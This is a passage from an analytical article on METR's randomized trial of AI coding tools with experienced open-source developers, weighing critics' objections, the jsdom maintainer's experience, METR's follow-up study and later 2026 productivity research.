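Another commenter replied that the earlier tasks had been easier. A model can often write a simple program well even from a clumsy prompt, but in a large codebase the result depends more on the developer's instructions. This is a good reply, since many of the earlier experiments did use small, artificial exercises. It also changes the objection, because inexperience now causes a slowdown only in combination with large, complicated projects, and METR had already listed the projects' size and unwritten rules as likely causes of the slowdown. Practice might help a developer explain such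 rules to an AI, though one participant told METR that some of this knowledge was very hard to put into a prompt.

Rush then pointed out that over 90% of the developers had reasonable prompting experience. He wrote that before METR had a result, this was the only kind of experience most outside reviewers had worried about. People generally thought Cursor was easy to pick up for anyone who knew VSCode, as most of the developers did. So METR had not overlooked an obvious flaw, but the common view that Cursor was easy to pick up could still have been wrong.

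METR had told the expert forecasters how experienced the developers were, and they still predicted a large speedup. The preliminary figure it gave them for the share who had used Cursor before was 25%, lower than the true 44%, so they believed the group was less familiar with the tool than it was. Becker recalled that when forecasters explained why this group might gain less than others, they mentioned the developers' expertise and the size of the projects but never the developers' familiarity with the tools.

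These forecasts show that few people expected a steep learning curve, but they are poor evidence that none exists. The forecasters were wrong about the result, possibly in part because they didn't consider a learning curve.

Rush conceded that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours and said that the trial "doesn't really speak to this". He also warned against treating one appealing cause as the whole explanation, when several had probably contributed.

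Willison accepted the warning and called it shallow to jump to a single factor, but admitted that he could not resist doing so. The developers' familiarity with their repositories now stood out most to him. He had not withdrawn the idea of a learning curve, but he no longer put it first.

### The baseline problem

Rush's remaining point is that if METR repeated the trial with very experienced AI users, AI could look more helpful even if nobody had become any faster with it. This is because people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. The table gives an invented example.

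| Developer | AI-disallowed | AI-allowed | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the tool | 100 min | 119 min | +19% |
| Experienced, and now faster with AI | 100 min | 85 min | −15% |
| Experienced, and now slower without AI | 140 min | 119 min | −15% |

The two experienced developers get the same score, but only one has learned to use AI better. The other takes as long with AI as the beginner does and can no longer do the work alone in 100 minutes.

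The right comparison depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to take AI away from the developer in the bottom row should expect the work to slow down, so −15% is the useful figure. Someone who wants to know whether AI has made that developer more productive than before should compare 119 minutes with the original 100, which is still a slowdown. Looking at the times in each condition separately would help distinguish the cases, provided the tasks were equally hard. METR has since listed experiments with fixed tasks among its options, which would make this easier.

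The baseline problem makes gains among heavy Cursor users harder to interpret, and Becker and colleagues raise it about the over-50-hours group. It does not rebut Shear, because it cannot explain why people with little Cursor experience slowed down. Nobody has shown that the developers in the trial lost any skill, and Rush said only that he could relate to the idea. One developer in METR's follow-up study compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This suggests that people come to dislike working without AI, but not necessarily that they get slower at it.

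That follow-up study included ten of the original developers, who by then may have had months of practice with AI. For them, METR estimated a change of −18%, with a 95% confidence interval from −38% to +9%. Shear and Willison would have predicted a change in this direction. But the tools had improved over the same months, and some participants withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, so it is impossible to tell from this figure how much of the change came from experience.

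## Other projects, other tasks and newer tools

Many critics accepted that AI had slowed the sixteen developers but doubted that the finding applied to anyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called well-understood open-source projects close to a worst case for AI tools, because the code has to meet each project's demands and the developer knows many details that the AI does not. Eric Raymond, a veteran open-source programmer, said the study looked "completely ridiculous". After talking to peers, he suspected that language models help far more with new projects than with fixing or improving large existing ones.

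The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed to earlier METR work in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues. With a gap that large, the same tool could slow one person down and speed another up. Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug in 100 minutes alone and 119 minutes with AI, while a contractor needs 500 minutes alone. Even if the contractor takes twice as long as the maintainer when both use AI, the contractor's time falls to 238 minutes, a 52% drop. Wildeford thought the trial's result was real but expected a different result for junior engineers, or for senior engineers on unfamiliar projects.

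The authors had said much the same, and some readers thought they were too modest. One online commenter accused them of reading their result as narrowly as possible. The commenter thought AI was more likely to slow developers down than speed them up, unless they were incompetent programmers doing routine work that needs little context. Another argued that experts matter most because they produce most of the value in software and research.

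The argument about experts is better because it holds even if the slowdown doesn't apply to everybody. METR wanted to know whether AI would speed up AI research, which is done by skilled people, but they may not work under the same conditions as a maintainer. A self-described "slop research coder" responded to the study by saying that people like them care less about each line of code and gain much more from AI.

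### What the trial's own data show

The trial included no beginners or small new projects, but its tasks varied enough for a partial test of the worst-case objection. AI slowed developers down more on the types of task they knew well. Before random assignment, developers also rated how much outside reference material each issue would require, from 1 (extensive documentation or searching) to 3 (working entirely from memory). The slowdown was larger on issues they rated 3.

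The developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time and estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that their own project had a helper function they hadn't known about.

Becker and colleagues call the evidence from the ratings moderate. They chose the cutoff between high and low ratings to make the groups roughly equal in size. Even an "unfamiliar" task usually belonged to a project the developer had worked on for years, so the ratings are weak evidence of how AI would affect a newcomer.

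AI slowed developers less on issues where they had forecast larger time savings, which counts against the commenter who expected AI to slow down nearly all competent work. But the slowdown disappeared only on issues where developers had expected AI to save at least a third of their time, so this result supports the critics less than it might seem to.

Nearly all the repositories were large and old, so the data cannot show how a project's size and age affected the result. Becker and colleagues instead compare their result with earlier experiments on small, self-contained tasks, two of which found that AI cut completion time by 56% and 21%. Those experiments also used different models and developers, so project size may explain only part of the difference. The paper's survey of earlier research lists three field studies of experienced developers working on familiar code, all of which found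 that AI increased output. These studies used measures that METR distrusts, such as lines of code and completed tasks, but their findings make it harder to attribute the slowdown to familiarity alone.

In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose that gains from AI tools are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases. They think this would explain most of the disagreement between studies, but they found no study designed to test it.

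### Unwritten rules in jsdom

One participant's account shows how a mature project can make AI slow to use. Domenic Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 work items over about five weeks, nine of them with AI allowed, and used Cursor's agent to write many tests for known bugs.

A jsdom test for a fixed bug should link to the original report and reproduce exactly what the user reported. Despite many examples in neighbouring folders, the AI left out the links, made up other things to test and added unnecessary comments. Denicola had to keep checking its work and refining his prompt. Eventually he got three or four good tests in a row, but then the output would go wrong again and he would have to restart the session. One test-writing task took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the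 hour he had forecast. His account shows where the time went, but it doesn't prove that AI slowed him down, because he might have overrun without it too.

None of these rules is difficult, and Denicola thought they would hardly matter on a new or throwaway project, where he could let the model write tests in its own style. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same problem when AI agents worked alone on several of the trial's repositories. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of an issue right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer then has to finish the work, and may find it quicker to write the whole change from scratch.

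Preparation might remove some of this overhead. Cursor lets users store standing instructions for a project, but Denicola didn't write any because he doubted that they would be worth the effort for nine tasks. He thought they would be worth it if he could use agents in his full-time job.

### Tasks and people outside the trial

METR asked developers to split up tasks longer than two hours, which made the sample less typical. One participant said the issues were his usual ones but "sampled from the small end". It is unclear how this affected the result, because short, well-defined tasks are easier both for an AI and for an expert working alone. The trial also excluded other parts of a maintainer's job, such as reviewing colleagues' code and discussing designs. Mowshowitz added that developers had to divide up their work before they knew whether they could use AI, which left them less room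 to organize it around the tool. This is a limitation, but it also prevented access to AI from changing how developers defined their tasks.

Bloom admitted that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe as a neat issue, although he thought AI might have helped more there. His choices do not bias the comparison among the tasks he submitted, since METR randomized those afterwards, but the trial may therefore understate how useful AI was across all his work.

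Heavy AI users may also have declined to join because they would have to give up AI on half their tasks. Nobody raised this with METR during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards they were unlikely to take part again for that reason. If heavy users gain more from AI than other developers, their absence would also make AI look less useful than it is. This was mostly speculation in 2025, but it became the main problem when METR tried to repeat the trial.

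### Newer models and the follow-up study

In the original trial's labelled recordings of AI-allowed work, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of issues, its thinking mode on 25% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. These models were up to date then, but by the time the paper came out, Bloom found the latest ones much more capable. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in February, but because of the newer models he found it much harder to believe that it still did in July. He thought anyone still citing the result as current three months later would be making a mistake.

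Denicola expected the biggest gains to come from running several agents at once. During the trial he had directed one agent on one task at a time. By July he would instead have written detailed instructions for all nine AI-allowed tasks, started an agent on each and reviewed their work as it came in.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a follow-up study that METR began in August 2025 using the same basic method. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had returned from the original trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. It paid everyone $50 an hour, a third of the original rate.

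| Developers | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither group on its own shows a clear speedup. The change since the original trial is clearer, because the estimates of +19% and −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart on the logarithmic scale if their errors are independent. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. However, the +19% includes six developers who did not return, so the two estimates do not compare the same group before and after.

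*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a change of −6% for the whole sample. The estimate was −12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and −25% for the developer who appeared to gain most.

Because of the problems described below, METR (2026) calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more AI was helping developers by early 2026 than a year earlier.

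| Problem in the follow-up | Probable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to do half their work without AI | Understates the time AI saves |
| 30% to 50% of developers surveyed held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Understates it |
| Lower pay gave developers less reason to accept those conditions | Makes both of the above worse |
| Some developers did not finish AI-disallowed tasks | Probably understates it |
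| Some worked on other tasks while an agent ran | Unclear |
| Some produced work of different quality with AI | Unclear |

Withholding even a few tasks could greatly change the measured effect. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone. If this developer submitted nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, on which AI saves 6%, and withheld one of the 20-hour tasks, the study would measure a change of −6% in completion time. Across all ten tasks, AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to about 19, a change of −50%.

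The 20 hours in that example is the developer's own estimate, and the original trial showed that developers can badly overestimate how much time AI saves them. But in both studies, AI did better on the tasks where developers expected it to help most. The missing tasks therefore probably had larger savings than the rest, even if those savings were smaller than developers believed.

Unfinished AI-disallowed tasks probably also make AI look less useful than it is, and they could have had the same effect in the original trial. This time, one developer finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks, so there was no way to compare their work with and without AI.

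The timing problem is harder to judge because it could bias the results in either direction. Suppose a developer runs agents on two tasks for the same hour and reports an hour for each. The study counts two hours of work when only one has passed, which makes AI look slower. A developer who reports only the minutes spent typing prompts might leave out time spent thinking about the task or checking the result, which would make AI look faster.

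METR considers the timing problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It concludes that the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, though it adds that the missing data seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks. This conclusion is reasonable, but the result gives no way to calculate how much larger the benefit is.

The follow-up most strongly supports the objection about who takes part and which tasks they submit, because developers told METR they were avoiding work without AI. Its results are also what one would expect if the original trial's models were out of date, although developers had gained practice with AI over the same period.

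The comparison between new and returning developers does not support the objection about mature repositories. If old, complicated projects were the main obstacle, the new group, whose projects were smaller and younger, should have gained more than the returning developers. Its estimated gain was smaller. However, the two estimates are only about one standard error apart, and METR did not randomly assign people to projects, so the objection remains open.

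### METR's later measurements

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same AI training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, or roughly 45% less time.

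Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold the work best suited to AI. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether either model helps. It also covers only one research task, which is very different from maintaining a large open-source project. Still, a difference that large between two models makes it risky to apply a result from early 2025 to current tools.

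METR also ran a survey, published in May, in which respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Work can double in value without taking half the time, because AI may lead people to do useful things they would otherwise have skipped. METR also had reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined, perhaps because they remembered the original trial.

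Later in the year, METR studied the feedback loop that had motivated the trial. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. The estimate covers the progress of a whole company, which also depends on computing power and staff, so it cannot be converted into time per task.

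### Code written and software delivered

Several much larger studies in 2026 measured how much programmers produce. Their percentages refer to output, so an increase favors AI, unlike an increase in completion time.

A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the gain was only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

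Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes for colleagues to review. The number of tasks the firms completed did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took more time and more of the code needed revision, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer.

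*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that had told its developers to double their output. By April 2026, each developer was submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for fixes. The researchers had no independent record of what each pull request achieved, so they could not check whether useful work had grown as much.

A developer can produce more while taking longer over each task. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, but the developer can run two at once, output rises by 68%. Conversely, a developer who writes code faster will not deliver more software if the changes wait in a queue for review. METR's trial would have missed most of that delay, since it counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers but not the time reviewers spent reading the code.

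These studies neither replicate nor refute the slowdown, because they cover ordinary companies and mostly newer tools, and they did not randomly allow or forbid AI on individual tasks. Chen and Stratton put the growth in completed tasks at no more than 12%, but developers could still have finished their own part of each task much faster.
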